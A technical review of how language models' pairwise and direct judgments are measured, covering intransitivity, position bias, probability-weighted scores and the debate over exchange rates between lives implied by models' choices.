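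Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a model can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when it compares each pair in both orders. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare chatbots' answers to a large set of instructions, then checked whether each model's preferences among three chatbots' answers to the same instruction were consistent. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 4% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in ability and 8% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent for 21–23%, not far below the 25% that random choices would produce.

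Position bias was one cause of the judges' inconsistency. For stronger judges, presenting each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced a graded measure of inconsistency by 17–44%. The remaining inconsistency must have other causes.

These cycles had little effect on overall rankings. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged the judgments over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots. But comparing every chatbot with a single baseline gave different rankings for different baselines. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

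A low average rate of cycles is less reassuring for someone who has only one list to rank. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar found cycles in only 0.8–4.1% of triples, yet 33–67% of the documents they studied had at least one. Ten essays contain 120 triples, so at a rate of 1%, the teacher's list would have about one cycle on average.

The measured rate of cycles also depends on how researchers count them. Zeng and colleagues compared all pairs among 100 search results and counted a pair as tied if swapping the order changed the winner. Between 2.6% and 6% of triples were inconsistent, depending on the model, but fewer than 0.1% were strict cycles. In most of the other inconsistent triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences that are each too small to decide a comparison can add up to one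 that is large enough.

Training can reduce the problem somewhat. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) filtered a judge's training data to remove examples that cause cycles, which cut the judge's inconsistency by 13.8%.

### One ordering or several

Cycles could be noise around a single ranking, or they could arise because the model switches between several rankings. Suppose a model follows the ranking A-B-C in a third of its answers, B-C-A in another third and C-A-B in the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of the answers.

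In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people by which one a runaway car should hit, with 50 items in each set. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

The researchers looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Any statistical model with one score per item and independent noise obeys this rule, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Nearly every combination of language model and task broke it by more than chance would explain. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive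 and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at each wording and order separately. This is a good control for wording but a weaker one for position, because a constant position bias can create cycles when each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.2, the first slot adds 1 to an item's score, and the items always appear in alphabetical order. Then A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.3, and C beats A by 0.2.

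The test that pools both orders is better evidence against position bias. When both orders are equally common, a constant bias δ shrinks the gaps, but an item's win rate still rises steadily with its lead, so the rule holds. A bias that varies from pair to pair could still break the rule.

To look for several rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right].$$

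Here π_k is how often the model uses ranking k, θ_ik is item i's score in that ranking, and α_k is the share of choices made at random. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the others and predicted the hidden choices. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to nearly 5, the maximum the researchers allowed. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

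A model that needs several rankings to describe its choices does not necessarily hold several sets of values. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, yet four of the seven models needed two or more rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items.

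The number of rankings is also uncertain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less reliable with five. The researchers acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like extra rankings. The mixture has no terms for wording or order, so differences between the four prompts may appear as differences in preference.

### A study in which one ranking worked well

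A study of film preferences gives a more favourable picture of a single ranking. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two films they preferred. Each model made 20,000 comparisons among 200 films at temperature 0, with the order of the two films random each time. Jee and Shaw then checked whether a Bradley-Terry ranking suited the data:

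| Check | Result across models |
|---|---|
| Same comparison asked ten times | 96–100% agreement with the majority answer |
| Rankings from five separate runs | Average correlation of 0.83–0.93 |
| Three wordings of "which do you prefer?" | Average correlation of 0.84–0.88 |
| Triples that formed a cycle | 3.8–12.7% |
| Choices predicted correctly for unseen pairs | 69–83% |

Random choices would have produced cycles in 25% of triples. Choices simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry scores produced cycles in 16–20%, so the models were more consistent than the fit implied. The predictions reached 82–90% of the highest accuracy that the models' consistency allowed.

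These results are consistent with those of Chawla and colleagues, whose test also detects violations that fall short of a full cycle. A ranking can predict most choices and still be wrong about particular groups of items. Jee and Shaw's test was also easier for the models to pass, because choices at temperature 0 contain little of the random variation that the Bradley-Terry simulation adds.

High agreement between repeats at temperature 0 mostly shows that a model is deterministic. It doesn't show whether swapping the two films would change the answer. The correlations between runs are better evidence about order effects, because each run used new random orders and different pairs. They show that position bias didn't overwhelm the ranking. But a correlation between rankings can't detect whether the gaps between scores shrank, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of those gaps.

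Changing the question affected the rankings far more than repeating the study did. When Jee and Shaw asked which film the models would recommend to a general audience, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at only about 0.3.

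## Direct scores and pairwise scores tested against known values

Some items have known values, such as the difficulty of a sum that thousands of pupils have attempted or the length of a river. Researchers can use these items to test whether direct or pairwise scores are more accurate, which they can't learn just by shuffling the order of the items. They can't run this test on a language model's taste in films, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

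Most of the studies report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, so some researchers also report the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the scores and the reference values.

### Bunching and probability weighting

Direct scores bunch on different values in different models. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* had five open-weight models rate political texts from 1 to 9, one text per prompt, and even models from the same family agreed only moderately. The training text may partly explain the bunching. In one large training dataset, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about a million times each.

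Bunching produces ties, but some of the lost information survives in the model's probabilities. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and the printed score is usually the likeliest one. Probability weighting takes the average of all the possible scores instead:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_{s} s \cdot P(s)}{\sum_{s} P(s)},$$

where P(s) is the probability of score s. The denominator corrects for any probability that the model gives to answers that aren't on the scale.

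Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to two of the teacher's essays:

| Score | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 20% |
| 6 | 10% | 25% |
| 7 | 60% | 55% |
| 8 | 30% | 0% |
| Printed score | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted score | 7.20 | 6.35 |

The printed scores are tied, but the weighted scores put A well ahead.

Weighting also reduces the jumps that rounding causes when a list is reordered. If a shuffle changes the probabilities from 51% for a 7 and 49% for an 8 to the reverse, the printed score rises by a whole point, while the weighted score rises only from 7.49 to 7.51. Weighting doesn't remove the order effect, because the weighted score still changes a lot if the neighbouring essays change the probabilities a lot.

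*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the weighted average with the most likely answer in 120 cases and found the average more accurate in 92. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that weighted scores usually did better. The best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset.

Weighting helps little when a model is nearly certain of its answer, because almost all the probability is on one score. Llama-3.3-70B was so confident about campaign advertisements that its weighted scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, still bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1. Step-by-step reasoning can have a similar effect, since the model has often settled on one score by the time it finishes reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used weighted averages for single items or pairs, judges that answered without reasoning did better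 than those that reasoned first in 30 of 40 cases.

The method also requires access to the probabilities, which companies often restrict or withhold. GPT-4o's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of texts, at least one of the nine scores was not among them. The missing scores were improbable, so leaving them out does little harm. If no probabilities are available, the teacher can ask for the same score several times at temperature 1 and average the answers, which estimates the same quantity but costs more.

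### Weighted scores against pairwise scores

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* used three sets of texts: 334 survey answers, rated for fear of immigration; 935 campaign advertisements, rated for negativity; and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, rated for grandstanding. Online workers had already compared the texts in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model fit to their choices gave the reference scores. The language models either rated each text alone or compared the same pairs as the workers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B on 100 texts from each set, with five worked examples in every prompt.

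| Texts | Rank correlation: pairwise | Rank correlation: weighted direct | Error: pairwise | Error: weighted direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The weighted direct scores ranked the texts better than pairwise comparison did in all three sets. The researchers report that pairwise comparison beat unweighted scores, but their main results include only weighted ones, so it isn't clear by how much.

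Direct scoring compares less well on error. The pairwise scores were closer to the reference values on fear and grandstanding, and so were those from the two smaller Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. But the reference values also come from a Bradley-Terry fit, and a step on a 1–9 scale need not match a step in log-odds. The pairwise errors may therefore be smaller only because the pairwise scores and the reference values were built in the same way and so have a similar shape.

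Worked examples can also improve the ranking while making the distances between scores less accurate. They raised the rank correlation of Llama-3.1-8B's direct scores for grandstanding from 0.57 to 0.61, but increased the error from 0.16 to 0.39.

The human reference scores contain mistakes. The researchers picked 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen2.5-72B's direct scores and the reference scores put in opposite orders, mostly by a wide margin. They asked four people, two of them from the research team, which answer in each pair expressed more fear, without revealing how either method had ranked them. The majority agreed with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the reference on one, and the other 18 had no clear winner. The correlations in the table therefore probably understate how accurate the best scores were.

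Pairwise comparison did better than direct scoring in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026). The study used 360 school mathematics problems from a Dutch learning website, 60 in each of six areas such as addition, division and word problems. The reference difficulties came from the answers of thousands of pupils. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B either estimated the share of pupils who would solve a problem, to one decimal place, or chose the harder of two problems. The table gives the average rank correlation with the reference difficulties.

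| Method | Direct | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Printed answers, no examples | 0.486 | 0.730 |
| Printed answers, two examples | 0.580 | 0.708 |
| Token probabilities, no examples | 0.625 | 0.732 |
| Token probabilities, two examples | 0.672 | 0.723 |

Using probabilities and examples greatly improved the direct estimates but barely changed the pairwise ones. Together they reduced the advantage of pairwise comparison from 0.244 to 0.051. The remaining advantage was too small to distinguish from chance for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but it was still 0.096 for Qwen. The improved direct estimates cost 23 cents with GPT-4o, while the cheapest pairwise version cost more than five dollars.

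The averages combine very different results for subtraction and word problems. For subtraction, the improved direct estimates had a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as that of the pairwise scores. For word problems, their correlation was only 0.50, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for the pairwise scores.

Each pairwise score in this study combined 59 comparisons, while each printed direct estimate was a single random draw at temperature 1. This gave pairwise comparison an advantage unrelated to its format. Repeating the direct question 59 times and averaging the answers would have been fairer. With unlimited repeats, that average would approach the weighted score. Without examples, the weighted scores still trailed the pairwise scores by 0.107, so too few repeats can explain some but not all of the original gap.

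It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Worked examples don't explain it, since Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B ranked all three sets of political texts slightly better with direct scores even without them. The instructions may matter more. The prompts for the political texts explained at length what counted as fear, negativity or grandstanding. The mathematics prompts gave the pupils' grade, the topic and the time limit, and the model had to estimate what share of children would succeed. A model may be able to rank two sums by difficulty without being able to estimate whether 60% or 80% of eight-year-olds can do one of them.

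### Opinions of difficulty and actual difficulty

Good agreement with human judgement doesn't guarantee good agreement with what people can do. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, proposed a method called LLM compare, which asks a model which of two problems is harder and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the choices. They tested it with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of questions:

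| Questions | Reference | Correlation: o3 | Correlation: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,876 competition algebra problems | Difficulty labels | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 787 reading-comprehension questions | Test-takers' results | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 34 questions from an Indian entrance exam | Test-takers' results | 0.24 | 0.44 |

These Pearson correlations were much higher for labels than for results, though the questions also differed. Experts' ratings served as the labels for some competitions, and GPT-4o labeled the rest using those ratings as a guide. The bottom row is very uncertain because it covers only 34 exam questions.

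Ballon and colleagues also had the models rate the algebra problems directly from 1 to 10, but they didn't compare those ratings with the difficulty labels, so the study can't show which format is more accurate. The correlations that they do report leave the question wide open. For o3, the pairwise scores correlated at 0.80 with the labels and at 0.91 with the direct ratings. If r₁ and r₂ are these two correlations, the correlation between the direct ratings and the labels must lie between

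$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)},$$

which is anywhere from 0.48 to 0.98. The direct ratings could be far worse than the pairwise scores or far better.

A further test reversed 10% of the models' choices at random, and the new scores still correlated at more than 0.94 with the originals. This suggests that occasional random errors matter little, because they tend to cancel over dozens of comparisons. A bias towards one position or towards longer problems wouldn't cancel in the same way, and for the entrance exam each pair appeared in only one order.

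### When the model already knows a number

For some comparisons, a model could recall two numbers and check which is larger. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested whether models do this. They asked ten open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, for facts such as the lengths of rivers, populations of cities and capacities of stadiums. They also asked the models to compare pairs, such as which of two rivers was longer, using six wordings and both orders for each pair.

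On average, a model's numbers put the pairs in the right order much more often than its direct choices did, so when the two disagreed, the numbers were usually right. The smallest models' choices were barely better than guesses.

The researchers then looked for shortcuts that could explain the bad choices. One is popularity, since famous mountains are often high. Another is word association. In their word data, Palermo is closer than Islamabad to words like "largest" and "populous", although Islamabad has nearly three times as many people. The third is position in the prompt.

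These cues are correlated with one another and with the right answer, so the researchers built a balanced subset of the questions. In it, each cue favoured the right answer half the time, whatever the other cues favoured and whether or not the model's own numbers were right. They could then divide a model's accuracy when a cue was helpful by its accuracy when the cue was misleading. A ratio of 1 means the cue made no difference.

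Position had a stronger effect than popularity or word association in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the slot the model favoured. The corresponding ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. For most of the small and medium-sized models, position mattered more than whether the model had the right numbers.

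The 32-billion-parameter models used their numerical estimates more selectively, tending to follow them when the two values were far apart, when the estimates were accurate, and when three wordings of the question produced similar answers. The smallest models showed little sign of this. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before choosing raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their choices still sometimes contradicted their estimates.

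The same check can help a user decide when to trust a model's numbers: the user asks for each number in several wordings and compares the answers. Wide disagreement is a good reason to doubt a number, though agreement doesn't prove that it is right.

The study's method favoured direct scores in two ways. When an answer contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the true value. They also counted individual pairwise choices instead of fitting scores to many of them. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons made in both orders might have done considerably better, though it wouldn't have removed the effect of popularity.

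The results also apply to facts, whereas a model has no stored mark to recall for a new essay. They are therefore more relevant to someone who asks for heights, prices or dates than to the teacher.

### Finer scales and whole-list rankings

Direct scores sometimes do worse than other formats only because the scale is too coarse. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had models judge how relevant search results were to a query, either by scoring each document alone or by putting a list of documents in order. They used human relevance labels as the reference. The table gives GPT-4o's ranking quality for the top ten results, averaged over ten public test sets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

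| Format | Average ranking quality |
|---|---|
| Single documents, 2 levels | 0.527 |
| Single documents, 3 levels | 0.558 |
| Single documents, 5 levels | 0.568 |
| Single documents, 7 levels | 0.574 |
| Single documents, 11 levels | 0.571 |
| Ranked list | 0.585 |

Going from 2 levels to 7 closed about four-fifths of the gap, and more than half of that came from adding a third level. Adding levels beyond 7 brought no further gain on average. This fits the finding by Gondara and colleagues that models use a 0–100 scale as if it had only 7 to 12 levels. On one test set of arguments about controversial questions, finer scales made the ranking steadily worse.

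With 11 levels and four models, list ranking was significantly better in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and test set, all on the same three test sets. However, these public test sets may have been in the models' training data. Memorised answers would improve results in any format, making the formats look more alike than they are. Godfrey and colleagues therefore built two new test sets from tax documents, with relevance labels collected after the models' training data ended. On these, list ranking was significantly better in almost every test, though only slightly for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

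The researchers also asked for scores and a ranking in the same list prompt, then compared how well these joint scores and single-item scores separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones. At least one of their two list methods did significantly better than single-item scoring in 10 of 40 combinations, but both did significantly worse in 15 or 17, depending on the measure. Seeing other documents can help a model sort a list while making its scores less useful. This is possibly because the model scored long lists in several overlapping parts, and an 8 in one part may not mean the same as an 8 in another.

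### What else changed along with the format

Direct scoring did worst with the coarsest answers, which were yes-or-no labels for relevance and difficulty scores with one decimal place. Finer scales and probability weighting removed most of the disadvantage, and for the political texts they made direct scoring better than pairwise scoring. Pairwise scoring remained more clearly better for word problems and tax documents. Perhaps the models were less able to apply the scale there, but neither study tested this.

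Only one of the five studies in the table isolates the effect of order. In the others, the formats differ in several ways at once.

| Study | How it handled order | Other differences between the formats |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* | Averaged both orders of each pair | About 20 to 38 pairs per text, against one direct score |
| Kolesnikova and colleagues | One random order per pair | 59 comparisons per problem, against one direct estimate |
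| Ballon and colleagues | One order per pair in the smallest set | No accuracy test of the direct ratings |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Tested each pair in both orders and measured the difference | Different wordings for numbers and choices |
| Godfrey and colleagues | Started from the order of a keyword search | Repeated passes over the list, using about 3.4 times as many tokens |

The starting order in the search experiment may have helped list ranking. A keyword search already puts many relevant documents near the top, so a model biased towards leaving documents where they are would get some of the ranking right without judging relevance. Repeating the experiment with a random starting order would show how much of list ranking's advantage comes from the keyword search's order.

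Position bias probably doesn't explain why direct scores ranked the political texts better than pairwise comparison did but did worse on the mathematics problems, because the way the two studies handled order should have favored the opposite result. The political study averaged both orders, which should help pairwise comparison. The mathematics study showed each pair in one random order, which leaves position bias in the data as extra noise.

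## A disputed application: measuring what language models value

No one knows how much a language model values a life in Nigeria or a new car. The only evidence is what the model says and does, so a flaw in the questions or the statistics can affect the result without anyone noticing.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and concluded that large models have coherent values of their own. In their most striking example, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model may deny this preference when asked directly, so the only evidence for the claim is the pairwise choices and the scores fitted to them.

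### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They collected ten answers in each order and pooled them. They tested about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on outcomes that had close scores and few comparisons so far.

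They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average, called its utility, and its own variance. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50% for a simulated model that answered at random. Across 23 models, the choices of more capable models were generally easier to predict this way.

To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes with quantities in them, such as a number of people from one country being saved. For each country X, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of people N:

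$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

An exchange rate comes from finding the quantities at which two curves have the same height. If N people from country X have the same utility as M people from country Y, then

$$M = N^{a_X/a_Y}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}\right).$$

When both curves have the same slope a, one life in X is worth exp((b_X − b_Y)/a) lives in Y. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and X's curve is 1.15 higher than Y's. The exchange rate is then e^2.3, or about 10. If the gap were half as large, the rate would be about 3.2.

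Because of the exponential, a shallow slope can make the rate enormous. If a model's utility barely rises between saving 10 people and saving 1,000, it takes a huge number of people to make up for a modest gap between the curves. With a slope of 0.04 and a gap of 2, the rate is about 5 × 10²¹. The first version of the paper contained a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹, in a chart comparing the wellbeing of particular individuals. The researchers left out items whose utilities were too far from the fitted curve, but this doesn't exclude shallow slopes, because a nearly flat curve can fit very well.

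If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with N. When X's slope is twice Y's, one X life equals ten times as many Y lives at N = 10 as at N = 1.

Multiplying all the utilities by the same number leaves the exchange rates unchanged, so a model that chose more erratically, but equally so on every question, would have the same rates. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a simpler model of choices, in which an exchange rate is the ratio of two weights. The paper reports medians because the rates have no upper limit and a few extreme values can dominate an average.

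### Does always choosing one slot mean indifference?

After the paper came out, readers found questions on which a model changed its choice when they swapped the order of the options. One critic asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. The model had a 68% chance of choosing the money when saving the person was option A, but a 99.999% chance of choosing to save the person when that was option B. The critic suspected that if the analysis assigned a value to the favoured position itself, that position would be worth many lives.

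The authors replied in a new appendix that a model with no preference still has to answer, and that always picking the same letter is its way of expressing indifference. In that case, averaging the two orders gives the right result, 50–50. Mazeika and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence:

- GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised it to $10,000, and the car when they lowered the money to $1,000.
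- When models had no clear preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Each model's bias mostly went in one direction.
- Averaging the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices on new pairs, for a wide range of models.

This evidence fits indifference, but most of it fits equally well with a real but weak preference hidden by position bias. A model that slightly prefers the car will choose "A" in both orders until the amount of money is large or small enough to overcome the bias. Averaging across the two orders will also improve the predictions in either case, because it cancels much of the bias.

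The explanations make different predictions that researchers could test:

| Test | Indifference | Constant bias hiding a preference | Bias that varies with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model picks the same slot in both orders | Only for ties | For pairs with a gap smaller than the bias | Possibly for pairs with a large gap |
| Probability of choosing one item, added over the two orders | 100% | More than 100% for the preferred item | Usually more than 100% for the preferred item |
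| Gradually improving one item | A small improvement breaks the tie | The slot decides until the gap exceeds the bias | The item can start winning and then lose again |

The model in the critic's example mostly chose slot B in both orders, but its answers still fail the probability test for indifference. It had a 32% chance of choosing the life in one order and a 99.999% chance in the other, which adds up to 132%. If the bias was equally strong in both orders, averaging the log-odds implies a preference for the life of more than 200 to 1. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 66%, or odds of only about 2 to 1.

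That example may not be reliable. The paper's lead author tried the question with the life in slot A and found that GPT-4o-mini almost always saved it. When the critic tried again with an identical prompt each time, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) had a similar problem with GPT-4o, whose rate of "yes" answers to a moral dilemma fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. The first paper's fitted utilities put nearly all sums of money below saved lives, so averaging did recover the sensible ranking.

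Twenty sampled answers are often too few to distinguish indifference from a preference hidden by position bias. Suppose a model's preference has log-odds of 1, enough to choose the preferred item 73% of the time without any bias, and its position bias has log-odds of 5. It will choose the favoured slot 99.8% of the time when the preferred item is there and 98.2% of the time when it isn't. If the 20 answers are split evenly between the two orders, they will all name the same slot about 81% of the time, and an indifferent model with the same position bias would usually give the same result. Token probabilities would show the difference.

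A constant position bias shrinks the gaps between scores but doesn't change which quantities are equally good, so in principle it doesn't change exchange rates. A bias that varies with the pair can distort them. Suppose a model values lives in X and Y equally and prefers either to some reference outcome by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If its position bias is 0 when X is compared with the reference and 2 when Y is, averaging the two orders gives gaps of 1.00 for X and 0.45 for Y. If scores rise by 0.5 for each unit increase in the natural log of the number of lives, one life in X now appears to be worth e^(0.55/0.5), or about three, lives in Y. Direct comparisons between X and Y would pull the estimate back towards equality, but they may be a small part of the data.

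The bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a consistent direction, which is evidence against the most damaging kind of variation, where the favoured slot changes from pair to pair. The bias may still be stronger for some pairs than for others. Order effects were also limited in GPT-4o, which chose the same outcome in about 90% of its answers on average, with both orders pooled. The critic came to find the indifference argument plausible and focused instead on how the model interprets the question.

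### Spelling out what happens to the other people

The question "Which state of the world would you prefer?" can mean either "Which would you bring about, at the expense of the other?" or "Which would you rather hear had happened?" When the critic asked GPT-4o-mini to explain its choice of the $30, it wrote about the benefit of having the money and didn't mention that anyone would die as a result.

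The critic therefore added the missing consequence to each option. For example, the option "600 Christians are saved" now also stated that 500 Muslims die. The table shows, for GPT-4o, how many lives in each group equalled one life in the reference group.

| Lives compared | Original wording | Consequences spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

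The order of the groups stayed the same, but the rates moved much closer to 1. On the logarithmic scale used to calculate them, the gap between US and Japanese lives shrank by 72% and the gap between Christian and atheist lives by 82%. The critic also got 6.2 with the original wording, compared with the published figure of roughly 10, although the lead author reports nearly identical rates from repeated runs.

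The lead author replied that the researchers had deliberately asked the model to judge news relative to what it already assumes about the world. New wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities may reasonably change. This defends the consistency of the scores but makes "the value of a life" a poor name for them. The critic pointed out that news of an American cured of malaria also reveals that an American had malaria, which is surprising and bad. News of a Nigerian cured of malaria carries much less of this bad news, so a model could prefer it while valuing both lives equally. The lead author answered that the experiment used terminal illness, which exists everywhere, but the critic still thought the problem applied.

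Mazeika and colleagues tested changes of wording, language, option labels and spelling, and found high correlations between the resulting utilities. But those tests covered outcomes as different as receiving a mug and an asteroid striking the Earth. Over such a wide range, the correlation can stay high even if the small gaps between nationalities change several-fold.

Values can keep the same order while their sizes change, as the students' prices did in Ariely and colleagues' experiment. A good fit under one wording therefore doesn't show that another wording would give the same exchange rates.

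### Newer models, and models that reason

In October 2025, another writer applied a similar method to newer models and again found large differences between groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving a white person was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person. GPT-5's choices implied almost equal values for most racial groups, but about a twentieth as much for white people. The values implied by Grok 4 Fast's choices were close to equal across race and sex. The unequal rates are therefore not unique to GPT-4o, though a shared method would reproduce any flaws in the original questions.

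In this replication, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the immigration-related groups and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. This is hard to explain as a value placed on people, because the two terms describe largely the same people. Writers who use them tend to have different attitudes, and the model seems to have responded to the connotations of the words. The same could be true of comparisons between nationalities or religions, where there is no neutral second name to test it with.

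Reasoning may make a large difference. In the discussion of the original paper, its lead author wrote that letting models reason before choosing brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", and that the team would soon add these results. The version published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, doesn't include them. Without the figures, readers can't tell how much inequality remained, or whether reasoning changed the models' preferences or led them to treat the question as one about equal treatment. Some readers took the comment to mean that the effect disappears with reasoning, but the lead author didn't claim that.

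The lead author likened the two sets of answers to fast and slow thinking in people, and agreed that a model doesn't have one utility function for all situations. That leaves open which answers matter, because a system that makes quick decisions might behave more like the models that answered immediately, while one that deliberates might not.

### Stable preferences or answers shaped by the question

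If models have real but noisy preferences, different ways of asking should give similar results once the noise averages out. If the question largely creates the answer, each way of asking may give consistent results that disagree with the results of other ways. Three experiments from 2026 help to separate these possibilities by comparing formats or varying the options.

In the experiment on task preferences, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which of two tasks they would rather do. The twelve tasks included designing a deep-sea creature, planning to sabotage nuclear power plants, and doing nothing. The models answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. The experimenter fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and set the score for doing nothing to zero, so a positive score meant that the language model preferred a task to doing nothing.

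The scores had the same signs for both models and both formats, but their sizes differed substantially. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left few comparisons and wide confidence intervals at the bottom of the scale. Even so, some intervals for the two formats didn't overlap. The models may have chosen more consistently in one format without changing their preferences, since that also makes Bradley-Terry scores larger in size. If that were the whole explanation, the scores in one format would be a constant multiple of those in the other, which is easy to check.

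The experimenter also offered the models pairs of tasks to do one after the other. If the scores measured a quantity like benefit, the score for two tasks might be close to the sum of their separate scores. The pair scores and the sums were correlated, but not closely. Haiku ranked doing nothing below many single tasks and above sequences of those same tasks. That ranking could be reasonable for someone who enjoys one task and finds two tiring, but it means the scores don't simply add up.

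#### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The experiment on gambles compares choosing between two options with giving each a number directly. Suppose one bet offers an 80% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $40. Both are worth $8 on average. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one.

Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 did the same. For each of 28 pairs of bets, the experimenter asked each model in separate conversations which bet it preferred and what price it would sell each one for. The choice questions presented the bets in both orders equally often, and each pricing question contained only one bet. Anchoring on an earlier number or favoring one position therefore could not explain a disagreement between a model's choices and its prices.

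Let c be the share of choices in favour of the safer bet and v the probability that the safer bet gets the higher price. If the answers are independent, a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices disagree with probability

$$c(1-v) + (1-c)v.$$

With c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, they disagree 59% of the time. The smallest disagreement compatible with these two figures is |c − v|, or 45%, so random variation can account for at most 14 percentage points of the disagreement. The table gives the averages over all four models.

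| Reasoning setting | Total disagreement | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier higher | Smallest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48.4% | 38.9% | 34.2% |
| Highest | 30.7% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

More reasoning cut the disagreement that random variation could explain by about three-quarters, from 14.2 to 3.6 points, but cut the remaining disagreement by only a fifth. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one bet was plainly better, so they could compare bets competently.

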